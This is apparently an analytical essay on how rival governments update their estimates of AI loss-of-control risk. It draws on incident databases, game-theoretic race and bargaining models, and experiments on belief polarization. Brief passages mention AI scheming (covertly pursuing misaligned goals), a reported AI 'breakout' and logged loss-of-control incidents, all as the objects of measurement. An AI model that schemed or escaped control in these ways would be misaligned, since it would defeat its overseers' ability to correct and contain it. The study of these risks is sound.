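Anyone who counts near misses must first take a position on the link. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) presents a method for finding cases of *scheming*, which it defines as covertly pursuing misaligned goals, in material that people post online. It also counts behavior that "may be a precursor to" scheming. Someone who believes the security account could accept that all these events happened and still deny that they were precursors to anything.

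### What the incident databases contain

Many small AI incidents have been recorded. The AI Incident Database is a public collection whose human editors review submitted reports, mostly news articles. It recorded 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 for 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that gathers news stories automatically. When Mengesha, Owen and colleagues compared the two in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (2026), the database held 1,460 incidents and the monitor held 9,218, along with 5,312 "hazards" that could plausibly have led to incidents.

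Editors of the AI Incident Database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, most of which had little to do with losing control of AI. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) placed 11 of them under agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse, while scams and impersonation accounted for 27. Atherton warns against treating such clusters as measures of frequency, since they partly reflect what the editors had been researching. For example, one batch of entries from Kosovo came from a deliberate search of local news.

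The Loss of Control Observatory, funded by the UK's AI Security Institute, concentrates on the more relevant cases. The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) reported that the Observatory logged more than 300 in July 2026, almost double the June figure. Chinese readers could find the same numbers in Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), which gave 306 for July, 158 for June and 1,664 for the year so far.

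The Observatory depends on people posting about incidents on X, and most of them are software developers, according to Eastern Eye (2026), so it probably misses many cases. The July breakout at OpenAI may also have made developers more likely to report what they saw. To the extent that publicity explains the increase in reports, that increase has a likelihood ratio close to 1. The OECD's monitor then logged news of the increase as a separate entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), so anyone who adds up the two sources counts some events twice.

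Even an accurate count would combine three things that Mengesha and colleagues separate: how readily people report incidents, how widely they use AI, and how often each use does harm. They estimated that US conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it rose from about 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. Over the same period, conversations in which users sought support on the subject rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so the harm per conversation fell by more than 40 percent. Two governments using these estimates could cite different trends, one the rising total and the other the falling rate.

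The record is also uneven across countries. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) counted 424 incidents from the United States and 53 from China in another database, AIAAIC. American systems may fail more often, or reporters and submitters may just notice more of their failures.

### How far coders agree about causes

To learn about H from incidents, governments need to know why the incidents happened, which is harder to code than what happened. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) analyzed 1,331 incidents involving children. Two people independently coded a sample of 150. Their agreement was acceptable on the type of harm but only moderate on how the AI had failed.

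Other projects have measured agreement on different questions. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) had two expert reviewers classify the same ten incidents. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) collected 253 reported incidents involving AI agents and had AI models from different companies label the root cause and other features of each one. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) compared two people's labels for how organizations responded to incidents. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) had engineers classify the causes of technical failures in running AI services.

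| What the coders judged | Source | Records compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of harm | MIT | 10 | 0.31 (weighted kappa) |
| Risk level under EU law | MIT | 10 | 0.56 (weighted kappa) |
| Six features of agent incidents, including root cause | Wang and colleagues | 253 | 0.65 to 0.88 (kappa) |
| Responses to incidents | *When AI Fails, What's Next?* | 300 | 0.66 (share of labels in common) |
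| Causes of service failures | *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* | 31 | 0.89 (kappa) |

Kappa is 0 when coders agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The measures and samples differ too much for a strict ranking, and ten incidents is a very small test. Still, it makes sense that the engineers agreed most, since they had a shared rulebook with four categories and were classifying technical failures such as infrastructure faults. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that public databases contain only what people have reported or volunteered, and that identifying causes precisely takes more information.

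Coders can also reach high agreement because their rule settles the disputed question in advance. When a report names several causes, Wang and colleagues record the one closest to the agent's decision. A rule that picked the earliest cause might trace many of the same incidents to a weak sandbox or a carelessly granted permission. Coders could follow either rule consistently, but the first would produce a record that seems to favor the misalignment account, and the second would seem to favor the security account. The recorded facts also need checking, since Wang and colleagues had to correct 76 of their 253 records.

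Random coding errors do less damage, as long as everyone knows how common they are. If coders assign the wrong cause to one incident in five, true shares of 70 and 30 percent are recorded as 62 and 38 percent, and the number of findings needed rises from 13 to about 37. If all 11 agent and cybersecurity incidents from May to July bore on H and that pace continued, it would take about ten months to collect 37 findings. The lack of an agreed way to interpret incidents is therefore a bigger obstacle than the number of incidents.

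### When the technology keeps changing

All these calculations assume that the process behind the incidents stays the same. An observer who treats incidents as *exchangeable* thinks their order doesn't matter, so three bad years followed by seven good ones mean the same as those years in reverse order. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that someone who views an endless series this way must reason as if it had a fixed but unknown rate, which makes it possible to learn from a running total.

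Developers replace AI systems within months and modify them after failures. *Bayesian learning for the robust verification of autonomous robots* treats a major failure as a one-off event because engineers modify the robot afterwards to remove or reduce the cause. With no observations of such an event, the estimate of its rate depends heavily on the prior.

The two catastrophe rates can also be used to show how replacement affects agreement. Suppose that each year there is some chance that a new generation of AI makes the old record irrelevant. When that happens, each state goes back to its original probability. The table shows where the states' probabilities end up after an endless run of quiet years.

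| Yearly chance that old evidence stops counting | State 1: probability of the higher rate | State 2: probability of the higher rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 in 50 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 1 in 20 | 0.04 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| 1 in 5 | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.78 |

When the chance is one in five, even an endless run of reassuring evidence barely narrows the original gap of 0.80, because State 2 forgets the evidence almost as fast as it arrives.

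The states could escape this by treating generations as exchangeable. Each generation would then be one draw from a larger population, and experience with old systems would help show how common dangerous generations are. Suppose a new generation arrives every year, and either 90 percent or 10 percent of generations have the higher catastrophe rate. A government that starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favor of the 90 percent figure would need about 61 quiet years to reach 9 to 1 against it. But the misalignment account predicts that more capable systems will fail in new ways, and a government that expects this has a good reason to reject the approach.

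In 1994 the economist Mordecai Kurz proposed a theory of how disagreement can last when the process that produces events may keep changing. In his theory of *rational beliefs*, people know the long-run frequencies in the record but not the process that produced them, and a belief is rational if it implies those same frequencies. Many different beliefs can pass this test. For example, suppose incidents occur in 10 percent of months over the long run. State 1 thinks the chance is 10 percent every month. State 2 thinks it is 19 percent in half of the months and 1 percent in the other half, and believes it can tell which kind of month is coming. Both views imply the right average, but State 2's forecast is nearly twice State 1's in the months State 2 considers dangerous.

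State 1 could track how accurate State 2's predictions are. If State 2 can tell which kind of month is coming, it would take about 81 months on average, or nearly seven years, for that record to move an observer from odds of 9 to 1 against State 2's view to 9 to 1 in favor. By then developers would have replaced the systems many times, and State 1 could reasonably question whether State 2's skill at judging the old ones applies to the new ones.

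## What disagreement about risk does to two rivals in a race

Governments have to decide how fast to build AI long before they can tell from the accident record how dangerous it is. Their disagreement about H matters only if it changes what they do, and a small game shows when it does.

### From probabilities to choices

Two states each choose whether to race or slow down, without seeing the other's choice. Leadership in AI is worth 10 in total, and each state loses 20 in a disaster. Let p be the probability a state assigns to a shared disaster if both race. If only one races, that probability is p/2. The table shows a state's expected payoff.

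| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State slows | 5 | −10p |
| State races | 10 − 10p | 5 − 20p |

Racing adds 5 to a state's share of the prize and 10p to its expected losses, whatever its rival does. A state therefore slows only if its own p is at least 0.5 (we assume it slows at exactly 0.5, where it is indifferent).

Suppose both states start with a risk estimate of 0.4 but have different failure models. After an incident, State 1 might apply a likelihood ratio of 1/2 and lower its estimate to 0.25, while State 2 applies a ratio of 3 and raises its estimate to 0.67. State 1 then races and State 2 slows.

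| State 1's p | State 2's p | What happens | State 1 expects | State 2 expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.40 | Both race | −3 | −3 |
| 0.25 | 0.67 | Only State 1 races | 7.5 | −6.7 |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | Both race | −4 | −4 |
| 0.67 | 0.67 | Both slow | 5 | 5 |

In the top row, both states put the chance of disaster at 40 percent and race anyway, although each would get 5 if both slowed. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both would be better off cooperating. It arises here at any shared p between 0 and 0.5. States that agree the risk is large will both slow down only if both put it above the threshold.

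Agreement can even raise the chance of disaster. If the states with risk estimates of 0.25 and 0.67 compromised by averaging their log-odds, they would settle on 0.45 and both would race. An outside observer who puts the risk of a two-way race at 40 percent would estimate a 20 percent chance of disaster before the compromise and 40 percent after it.

While two rival states disagree about risk, the less worried one decides how much risk both bear. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls this the "unilateralist's curse". More racers make the problem worse because the least cautious one is then likely to be even less cautious. The paper cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries aiming to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the thinking people do. Several of the developers dismissed safety concerns.

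### Guessing what the rival believes

In this game a state can ignore its rival's beliefs, because its own restraint removes the same amount of risk either way. Suppose instead that one racer is enough to create the full danger, so that a lone racer gets 10 − 20p and the other state gets −20p. Slowing down while the rival races now gives up the lead and prevents nothing. A state that gives a probability q to its rival slowing will slow only if

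$$p \times q \ge \tfrac{1}{4}$$

State 2, which puts the risk at 0.67, will slow only if it is at least 37.5 percent sure that State 1 will too. State 1, which puts the risk at 0.25, would gain nothing by slowing even if it were certain that State 2 would slow. If State 2 knows how State 1 read the incident, it will expect State 1 to race and will race too. In the original game, the same two beliefs led one state to slow.

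Two states can end up racing because they wrongly believe they disagree. If both are at 0.67 but each sees only a 30 percent chance that the other will slow, both race.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) from the American policy institute RAND, presents a model of this kind. In it, both countries suffer the harm from a disaster if either one accelerates. When that harm is small compared with the expected gain from getting ahead, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. When it is larger, they face a *coordination game*, in which mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable. They conclude that incentives will favor acceleration until there are coordination mechanisms "grounded in a common knowledge of the global risks". Common knowledge requires more than shared evidence, since each government must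 also know that the other is alarmed.

The formulas in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* show that trust between rivals matters across a wide range of views about how bad losing control of AI would be. One case is a winner-takes-all race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) between two evenly matched states, with little technical uncertainty and a 15 percent chance that a winner who raced loses control. A state will join its rival's pause if it thinks losing control would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. It will pause alone only if it thinks that ratio is at least 8.9. Between those figures, its choice depends on what it expects the rival to do.

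The modified game also helps explain the bleaker result of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, in which the size of the catastrophe does not affect whether a player races. A state that is sure its rival will race expects a payoff of 5 − 20p if it races and −20p if it does not, so it races at any p. In that case, persuading both governments that H is likely would achieve nothing unless it also changed what each expected the other to do.

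*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that know the hazard exactly. Each would prefer to stop if the other did, but fears that its rival may be a type that never stops. When trust is low, every equilibrium leads to certain disaster. At intermediate trust, stopping at once and racing until disaster are both equilibria. When trust is high, two rational firms will very probably stop. A government that thought the risk negligible would look like the type that never stops, so low trust could come from believing that the other side has misread the accidents.

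In this model, if each firm can quickly detect that its rival has stopped, it is tempted to wait for the rival to stop first. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can therefore eliminate the early-stopping equilibrium, although even faster detection restores it.

### Waiting for the rival to come round

In the original game, State 1, which puts the risk at 0.25, expects a payoff of 7.5 from racing alone and 5 from a mutual slowdown, so it would agree to slow down in return for anything worth more than 2.5. State 2, which puts the risk at 0.67, would gain 11.7 if State 1 slowed down. If they can verify compliance, the two states can make a deal without agreeing about the danger.

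Whether State 2 should pay now depends on how it expects State 1 to learn. If State 1 gives the next incident a ratio of 3, its probability rises to 0.5 and it will slow down without payment. If it gives the incident a ratio of 1/2 again, its probability falls to 0.14 and the price of slowing it rises to 3.6. State 2 therefore has a reason to wait if it expects State 1 to become more worried, but it should pay early if it expects State 1 to find every incident reassuring.

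Economists have found a similar pattern in bargaining. In their models, two sides divide a fixed gain, chance decides who makes the offer in each round, and the sides disagree about who will make more of the offers. Ali (2006) gives a two-round example in which each side is certain it will make the final offer and take everything. Unless waiting greatly reduces the gain's value to them, no split in the first round satisfies both, so they wait.

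In *Bargaining without a Common Prior*, Yildiz proved that such delays disappear if both sides will stay optimistic for long enough. For example, suppose each round of delay destroys 10 percent of the gain and each side is certain that it will make every future offer. They hold out until the last round if six or fewer rounds remain after the current one, but settle at once if seven or more remain. They settle early because each knows that the other will be just as stubborn next round and would still have to be given almost half.

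Delays return in *Waiting to Persuade* (Yildiz 2004), where both sides revise their beliefs as they see who makes the offers. Suppose the gain from a deal shrinks by 1 percent each round, and each side expects to make 80 percent of the offers, about as firmly as if it had seen ten earlier rounds. Solving the model with these numbers gives eleven rounds without a deal and a settlement in the twelfth, with about a tenth of the gain lost. Both sides know this from the start, but each thinks the other will learn in the meantime that its beliefs are wrong.

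The two rivals still disagree when they settle. The probabilities they each assign to making the next offer add up to 1.29, down from 1.60 at the start. By then, new evidence changes their beliefs less, so neither expects to gain much by waiting for the other to change its mind. If they had held their opening beliefs ten times as firmly, they would have settled in the first round.

The buyer in Acemoglu and colleagues' trading game waited for the opposite reason, because the owner was not going to learn. That buyer could profit from the owner's mistake, whereas a government seeking a treaty needs its rival's consent. The bargaining models also treat the loss from delay as known. Two governments negotiating a slowdown would disagree about that loss too, because delay risks the disaster they disagree about.

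The two states will struggle to persuade each other by talking, because each benefits from the other's fear. In the original game, a state gains 5 + 10p when its rival slows, whatever it does itself. Each therefore has a reason to send frightening reports whether or not H is true, and the other has a reason to discount them. Slowing down first is more convincing, because only a state with a p of at least 0.5 would do it. This shows that the state is sincere, but it could still be wrong.

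### Wars between states with different priors

*Bargaining and the Nature of War* (Smith and Stam 2004) makes a similar argument about war. It models two nations that bargain while they fight. They start with different priors about who would win, and the fighting gives them shared evidence. Later disputes are less likely to lead to war after a long war than after a short one. If war does break out again, it tends to be shorter when the previous war was long and costly. Both results make sense if fighting brings the nations' beliefs closer together. Short of the disaster itself, an AI race has no equivalent to fighting that would do this for the rivals' beliefs about risk.

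Fey and Ramsay (2005), in *The Common Priors Assumption*, replied that even with the same priors, two countries can diverge after learning the same fact if they have different private information. In one of their examples, six possibilities are equally likely, and country A would win a war in possibilities 1 and 2. A's private information leaves it with 2, 5 and 6, while B's leaves it with 2, 3 and 5, so both put A's chance of winning at 1/3. Then both learn that possibility 3 is false. A had already excluded it and stays at 1/3, but B moves to 1/2.

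Fey and Ramsay also complained that blaming war on unexplained priors is no better than saying that nations fight because they like to. Like Harsanyi, they traced differences in belief to differences in information, which a theory should explain. However, they acknowledged that a common prior makes some wars hard to explain, because rational states that shared one would not fight if it were common knowledge that a settlement would leave both better off. Smith and Stam (2006), in *Divergent Beliefs in “Bargaining and the Nature of War”*, defended their approach as a useful way to study how rational actors who disagree might resolve their disagreement through war.

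The right remedy for AI rivals depends on which explanation of their disagreement is correct. If A and B in the example pooled their private information, only possibilities 2 and 5 would remain, and they would both put A's chance at 1/2. Exchanging laboratory findings could likewise bring two governments with private information about AI to agree. If the governments have different priors instead, they may need a deal that works even if they never agree.

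### What AI race models assume about learning

Most models of AI races leave out disagreement about the danger. In 2016, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an influential model in which teams trade safety for speed while unsure of each other's capabilities. In this model, knowing more about a rival's progress can make disaster more likely, because teams that find they are close together cut more corners. But every team knows how dangerous a given amount of corner-cutting is.

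Later models add other kinds of learning. In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed*, states learn over time how to make a technology safer and choose whether to wait for that knowledge or deploy early. When the rivals are highly hostile and the laggard is not far behind, the laggard is willing to risk deploying an unsafe version. Both states know the probability of disaster throughout.

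In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), the hazard grows as the leading firm's capabilities pull ahead of safety research. When the hazard is low, racing is the only equilibrium. At intermediate levels, firms may either race or pace themselves, and at high levels pacing is the only equilibrium. The firms know how the hazard depends on their capabilities, so they learn nothing about it from surviving another year.

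| Model | What players may be unsure of | What they learn during the race |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman | Each other's capabilities | Nothing |
| *Safety Not Guaranteed* | When the next advance will come | How to make the technology safer |
| Abraham and colleagues | Who will develop AGI first | Nothing about the danger |
| *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* | Whether superintelligence is possible and who would win | Nothing |
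| *Racing to Ruin* | Whether the rival is rational | Whether the rival has stopped |
| *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | In one version, the rival's hidden capabilities | Those capabilities, after a delay |

None of these models has two states that start with different estimates of the probability of disaster, or that revise their estimates differently after the same accident. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* leaves differing beliefs about the cost of catastrophe to future work. The omission matters most for the hopeful results, because a hazard high enough to make pacing the only equilibrium restrains both rivals only if both see it. In the worked game, State 2 sees enough danger to slow down, but State 1 does not.

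### Beliefs or interests?

A skeptic could say that this account overstates the role of beliefs, because states race for power and adopt whatever view of the danger suits them. A leader has reason to play the risk down, and a laggard has reason to play it up. Companies face the same suspicion. Fudenberg and Koh report that when the heads of American AI firms backed a slower pace in September 2026, critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect those firms' profits.

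The worked game shows why this is hard to settle. The threshold of 0.5 assumes that a disaster brings a loss of 20, and it would fall to 0.25 if the loss were 40. A state that assigns a probability of 0.3 to a disaster with a loss of 40 has the same expected payoffs as one that assigns a probability of 0.6 to a disaster with a loss of 20, so no choice in the game could distinguish them.

Whether a government sees racing as in its interest depends partly on what it believes racing would achieve. Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that racing makes strategic sense only if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that racing is most dangerous in that same case. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the benefits of racing may be overestimated and that racing provokes rivals to race. A government persuaded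 by either argument could slow down out of self-interest.

Clashing interests alone also can't fully explain a failure to agree. According to an essay from IGCC (2025), a University of California institute that studies conflict, clashing interests are necessary for war but not enough to cause it, because both sides could avoid its costs by settling. State 1 and State 2 could likewise both gain from any payment between 2.5 and 11.7. If they fail to agree, there must be another reason, such as distrust or the hope that the other side will change its mind.

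An outsider can separate a state's beliefs from its interests only where the two would lead to different behavior, as when the state is offered a verified mutual slowdown. Suppose verification takes 3 from each state's payoff, leaving it with 2. A state that puts p at 0.4 and races only for fear of being left behind should accept, since it expects −3 from a two-way race. A state that puts p at 0.1 expects 3 from the race and should refuse. But a state that expected to capture 8 of the 10 in a two-way race would also refuse at any p below 0.3. Accepting is therefore good evidence that a state takes the danger seriously, but refusing could reflect either disbelief in the danger or confidence in winning.

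The timing of a government's policy shifts also helps distinguish changed beliefs from interests. If a government changes course after an accident that did not affect the balance of power, its beliefs have probably changed. If it becomes alarmed whenever it falls behind and relaxes whenever it catches up, interests are the more likely explanation.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) held the competition fixed and varied only the risk. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster and paid more immediately, but it built up risk to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The maximum affected people's choices, but so did their opponents' behavior, their own early choices and the fear of falling behind. Each player's risk affected only that player, so the experiment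 didn't test how people behave when they disagree about a shared danger.

Private records would be the best evidence of whether a real government raced because it doubted the risk. If its classified estimates put H at 0.4 while its spokespeople dismissed the danger, disbelief was not why it raced. Such records often stay secret for decades.

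## Experiments on how people update after accidents

Researchers can't run controlled experiments on governments, but they can give supporters and opponents of a technology the same accident report and compare their responses. The study closest to the two governments' situation is about nuclear weapons.

### A false alarm that reassured one side and alarmed the other

In *Biases in the Assimilation of Technological Breakdowns*, Plous (1991) asked whether accidents that stop short of disaster make people feel safer. He divided participants by whether they thought nuclear deterrence made the United States safer or less safe. Everyone then read the same article about a real incident in which a false alert raised the country's readiness for nuclear war with the Soviet Union. The crisis lasted three minutes, until officials realized the mistake.

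Benoît and Dubra report that after reading the article, supporters thought deterrence was safer than they had thought before, and opponents thought it was less safe. Supporters' comments tended to focus on the safeguards that had worked, and opponents' comments on the breakdown. Plous also asked participants directly whether the safeguards or the breakdown mattered more. Those who chose the safeguards became more confident in deterrence, and those who chose the breakdown became less confident.

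Most participants already knew about the incident, though probably not in such detail. In another version of the experiment, participants read about near misses they had not heard of, and the groups' views again moved further apart.

Plous concluded that people interpret breakdowns in ways that protect their existing views. On his account, people who want to keep supporting deterrence decide for that reason that safeguards are what counts. Benoît and Dubra (2016) reverse this order in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*. They propose that people who trust safeguards support deterrence because earlier near misses reassured them.

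Plous also found that people who opposed nuclear energy were much more likely to think that the Chernobyl disaster was relevant to American reactors. Both opinions were measured at the same time, so it is again unclear whether opposing nuclear energy led people to see the disaster as relevant or seeing it as relevant led them to oppose nuclear energy.

Other details don't settle the question either. Participants who were highly involved in the issue moved apart the most, as Benoît and Dubra's theory predicts for people who know the existing evidence well, but they also have more reason to defend their views. The polarization in the version with unfamiliar incidents doesn't contradict the theory's prediction that unfamiliar kinds of evidence won't polarize a group, because those incidents were new examples of a familiar kind and raised the same question about safeguards and breakdowns.

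An experiment could test the two accounts against each other by first changing people's views about safeguards. Researchers would randomly assign participants to read good evidence either that safeguards matter most or that breakdowns do. Both groups would then read about the same near miss. Benoît and Dubra's account predicts that participants' reactions would depend on which evidence they had read, while Plous's account predicts that their reactions would still depend on their original view of deterrence.

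### The death penalty study

Plous's experiment resembles a more famous one. In *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979), Lord, Ross and Lepper surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and selected 24 firm supporters and 24 firm opponents of the death penalty. They gave each student two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it doesn't. Each student first saw a card with one study's results, then read about its methods and the criticisms of it, and wrote an essay explaining their reaction. The students then did the same for the other study. Along the way, they used scales from −8 to 8 to rate the studies and report how much their own views had changed.

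Both groups rated the study that agreed with them as more convincing, and both reported becoming more certain of their original view. Guess and Coppock repeated the procedure as part of a larger experiment in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2018). In an appendix to the published article (2020), they compare the original results with those of 118 people who took part online.

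| | Supporters, 1979 | Opponents, 1979 | Supporters, repeat | Opponents, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much more convincing they found the study showing deterrence | 3.2 | −2.2 | 4.1 | −2.2 |
| Reported change in support for the death penalty | 1.5 | −1.7 | 2.6 | −3.1 |
| Reported change in belief that it deters murder | 1.4 | −1.8 | 2.8 | −3.5 |

The result is therefore easy to reproduce. However, the last two rows show how people *said* they had changed. A supporter might put herself at 6 on a seven-point scale both before and after the experiment, and still report a large shift in favor. She can use the question to say again which side she is on, and she may not remember exactly where she started.

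Researchers can avoid this by asking for people's views before and after they see the evidence and calculating the difference. According to Guess and Coppock, no repeat of the study has found polarization when measuring change this way. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993), for example, found polarization in people's own reports of how their attitudes to capital punishment had changed. Benoît and Dubra note that Miller and colleagues did not find it when they compared attitudes before and after. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that genuine polarization occurs but is infrequent. They distinguished between people who move from a moderate view to an extreme one and people who start out neutral and merely form an opinion.

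Before-and-after measurement can miss polarization because someone who starts at 7 on a seven-point scale can't move any higher, and these experiments often select people with strong views. But this would hide polarization mainly among the most extreme participants, so it can't easily explain why the effect disappears for whole groups.

Guess and Coppock's main objection is that Lord and colleagues showed every student both studies, so they had no comparison group that saw other evidence or none. Without one, researchers can't tell how much of a change the evidence caused. Plous's experiment has the same problem, since everyone in it read about a breakdown.

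### Distrusting a study and still learning from it

A careful reasoner would trust a study less if it contradicted what they had good reason to believe, so the pattern in the first row of the table, on how convincing people found each study, could arise without bias. Suppose four studies in five are sound and always find the truth, while the fifth is no more accurate than a coin toss. A supporter who is 90 percent sure that the death penalty deters murder would put the chance that a study is sound at 88 percent if it found deterrence and 44 percent if it didn't. An opponent who puts the chance of deterrence at 10 percent would give 44 percent if the study found deterrence and 88 percent if it didn't.

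The supporter and the opponent disagree about which study to trust, but both should give a finding of deterrence a likelihood ratio of 9 and a finding of no deterrence a ratio of 1/9. The contrary study alone would take the supporter from 90 percent to 50 percent. After reading both studies, she would be back at 90 percent and the opponent back at 10. People can therefore trust studies that support their view more than studies that contradict it without moving further apart.

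Something similar seems to happen when evidence is unwelcome. Benoît and Dubra discuss a 1987 experiment by the psychologist Ziva Kunda, whose participants read an article saying that women who drink a lot of coffee are at high risk of fibrocystic disease. When the article described the disease as serious, women who drank a lot of coffee found it less convincing than women who drank little. When it described the disease as harmless, the two groups found it equally convincing. But with both versions, the women who drank a lot of coffee put their own chance of getting the disease about 30 percent higher than the women who drank little did. They seem to have believed the threatening version as much as the harmless one, even though they were more critical of it.

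A government's public reaction to an incident report may be misleading in the same way. Officials who dismiss a rival's disclosure as hype might still privately raise their estimate of the danger.

### What happens with a comparison group

Guess and Coppock ran three experiments in which they randomly decided what evidence each person saw. The first surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans about ten days after a mass shooting in Orlando in 2016. Participants saw graphs from an invented article suggesting that gun control reduces gun deaths and assaults, or graphs suggesting the opposite, or nothing. In the second, 1,169 people recruited online watched videos about the minimum wage. In the third, 686 people read two reports on the death penalty, each of which found that it reduced crime, increased crime or had no clear effect. (The last two totals include corrections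 from *Errata on Guess and Coppock (2020)*, which left the conclusions unchanged.)

The table shows the average effects after adjusting for participants' earlier views and backgrounds. "Opponents" and "supporters" are people who opposed or supported the policy at the start.

| What the researchers measured | Evidence shown | Opponents | Supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share wanting stricter gun laws | For | +2 points | +1 point |
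| | Against | −3 points | −7 points |
| Preferred minimum wage | Two videos for | +$0.60 | +$1.40 |
| | Two videos against | −$0.70 | −$1.70 |
| Belief that the death penalty reduces crime (1 to 7) | Each report for | +0.31 | +0.12 |
| | Each report against | −0.20 | −0.36 |
| Support for the death penalty (1 to 7) | Each report for | +0.07 | +0.01 |
| | Each report against | −0.04 | −0.33 |

Every shift in the table is in the direction of the evidence, though some are too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers also measured two other outcomes, and 23 of the 24 estimates in total had the expected sign. The exception was a tiny change in supporters' views on specific gun policies. In the minimum wage and death penalty experiments, the effects had weakened but were still present at least ten days later.

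The third experiment also tests the 1979 conclusion directly. People who read one report on each side believed more strongly that the death penalty reduces crime than people who read two inconclusive reports. The difference was 0.28 points among supporters and 0.30 among opponents, and only the second figure is statistically significant. These results don't suggest that mixed evidence drives the two sides apart.

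Coppock continued this line of work in a book, *Persuasion in Parallel*, which combines original experiments with replications and reanalyses. The title refers to a pattern in which people on opposite sides of an issue shift their views in the same direction by similar amounts, so they stay about as far apart as before.

This resembles the constant gap in log-odds between two states that agree on what an incident means. If two reports against the death penalty were replaced by two in its favor, belief that it reduces crime would rise by 0.96 points among supporters and 1.02 among opponents, so the gap would hardly change. The match is rough because answers on a scale from 1 to 7 are not log-odds. Even if a survey asked for probabilities, the gap between people's answers could shrink when they had all learned the same amount, as with the two states' probabilities for H.

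The evidence that people update in the same direction is stronger than the evidence that they update by similar amounts. Videos in favor of a higher minimum wage widened the gap between the two sides' preferred wages by $0.80, and videos against it narrowed the gap by $1.00. In one of the groups that saw a video from each side, answers were also much more spread out than in a group that watched neutral videos. Guess and Coppock point out that this could happen if some people responded more than others, even if nobody moved against the evidence. They also acknowledge that averages can't rule out that some people did.

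The experiments also distinguish people's beliefs from the policies they want. Replacing two contrary reports with two favorable ones would change supporters' and opponents' beliefs about crime by nearly the same amount, but would raise support for the death penalty by 0.68 points among supporters and 0.23 among opponents. Opponents could accept the evidence about crime and still object to executions. Similarly, two governments might revise their estimates of AI risk by similar amounts and still disagree about whether to slow down.

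### Are near misses a special case?

Guess and Coppock's results don't contradict Plous's, because the two used different kinds of evidence. People don't need a theory of criminal justice to see which side a report of falling crime supports, but whether they see a near miss as good news depends on how much weight they give to safeguards.

The experiments most plausibly show that evidence seldom polarizes people when it clearly points one way, but sometimes does when people dispute which way it points. The experiments behind the second claim are weaker, since Plous had no comparison group. If both claims hold, a disaster with many deaths would probably move most people in the same direction, and a contained AI escape would probably divide them.

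Research on correcting false claims shows how much clarity can matter. In 2010 Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that conservatives who read a correction about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction became more likely to believe that Iraq had them. Benoît and Dubra note that the correction was muddled, because it said that Iraq had once had chemical weapons and that Saddam Hussein had decided to destroy them, but didn't clearly say that he did. The effect disappeared when Nyhan and Reifler used a plainer correction and a plainer question, though they also offered other explanations, such as a decline in the belief among Republicans in the meantime. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter later ran 36 versions of the experiment on various issues, and the correction backfired in only one.

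An incident report that describes an escape but leaves readers to guess how close it came to disaster is more like the first correction. Governments that disagree about safeguards could still draw different conclusions from a plainer report, but they would have to guess less.

### Balanced information about nanotechnology

People can also divide over a technology they have barely heard of. In 2009 the legal scholar Dan Kahan and colleagues compared Americans who read balanced information about the risks and benefits of nanotechnology with others who read none. People with different cultural outlooks had similar views if they had not read the information. Among those who had, people who favored hierarchy and individual freedom tended to see more benefit, and people who favored equality and collective responsibility more risk.

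Unlike the 1979 study, this experiment had a comparison group, so it is better evidence that balanced information can divide people. But it shows a different effect, because most participants had no settled view of nanotechnology to defend. They seem to have judged it by their broader attitudes to industry and authority.

Guess and Coppock summarize the theory behind this work, *cultural cognition*, which is that people may adopt a factual belief partly because it shows they belong to a group. This can make sense for an individual, whose opinion about climate change has almost no effect on the climate but may affect their friendships. It makes less sense for a head of government, whose opinion about AI could affect everyone.

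Cultural outlook can also influence what people think experts believe. Big Think's *Bias Overcomes Scientific Consensus* describes a survey of 1,500 people in which egalitarians were more likely to think scientists agreed on human-caused climate change, and less likely to think they agreed on the safety of burying nuclear waste. People with a more hierarchical and individualist outlook showed the opposite pattern. Two governments could therefore both promise to follow the scientific consensus on AI and still disagree about what it is.

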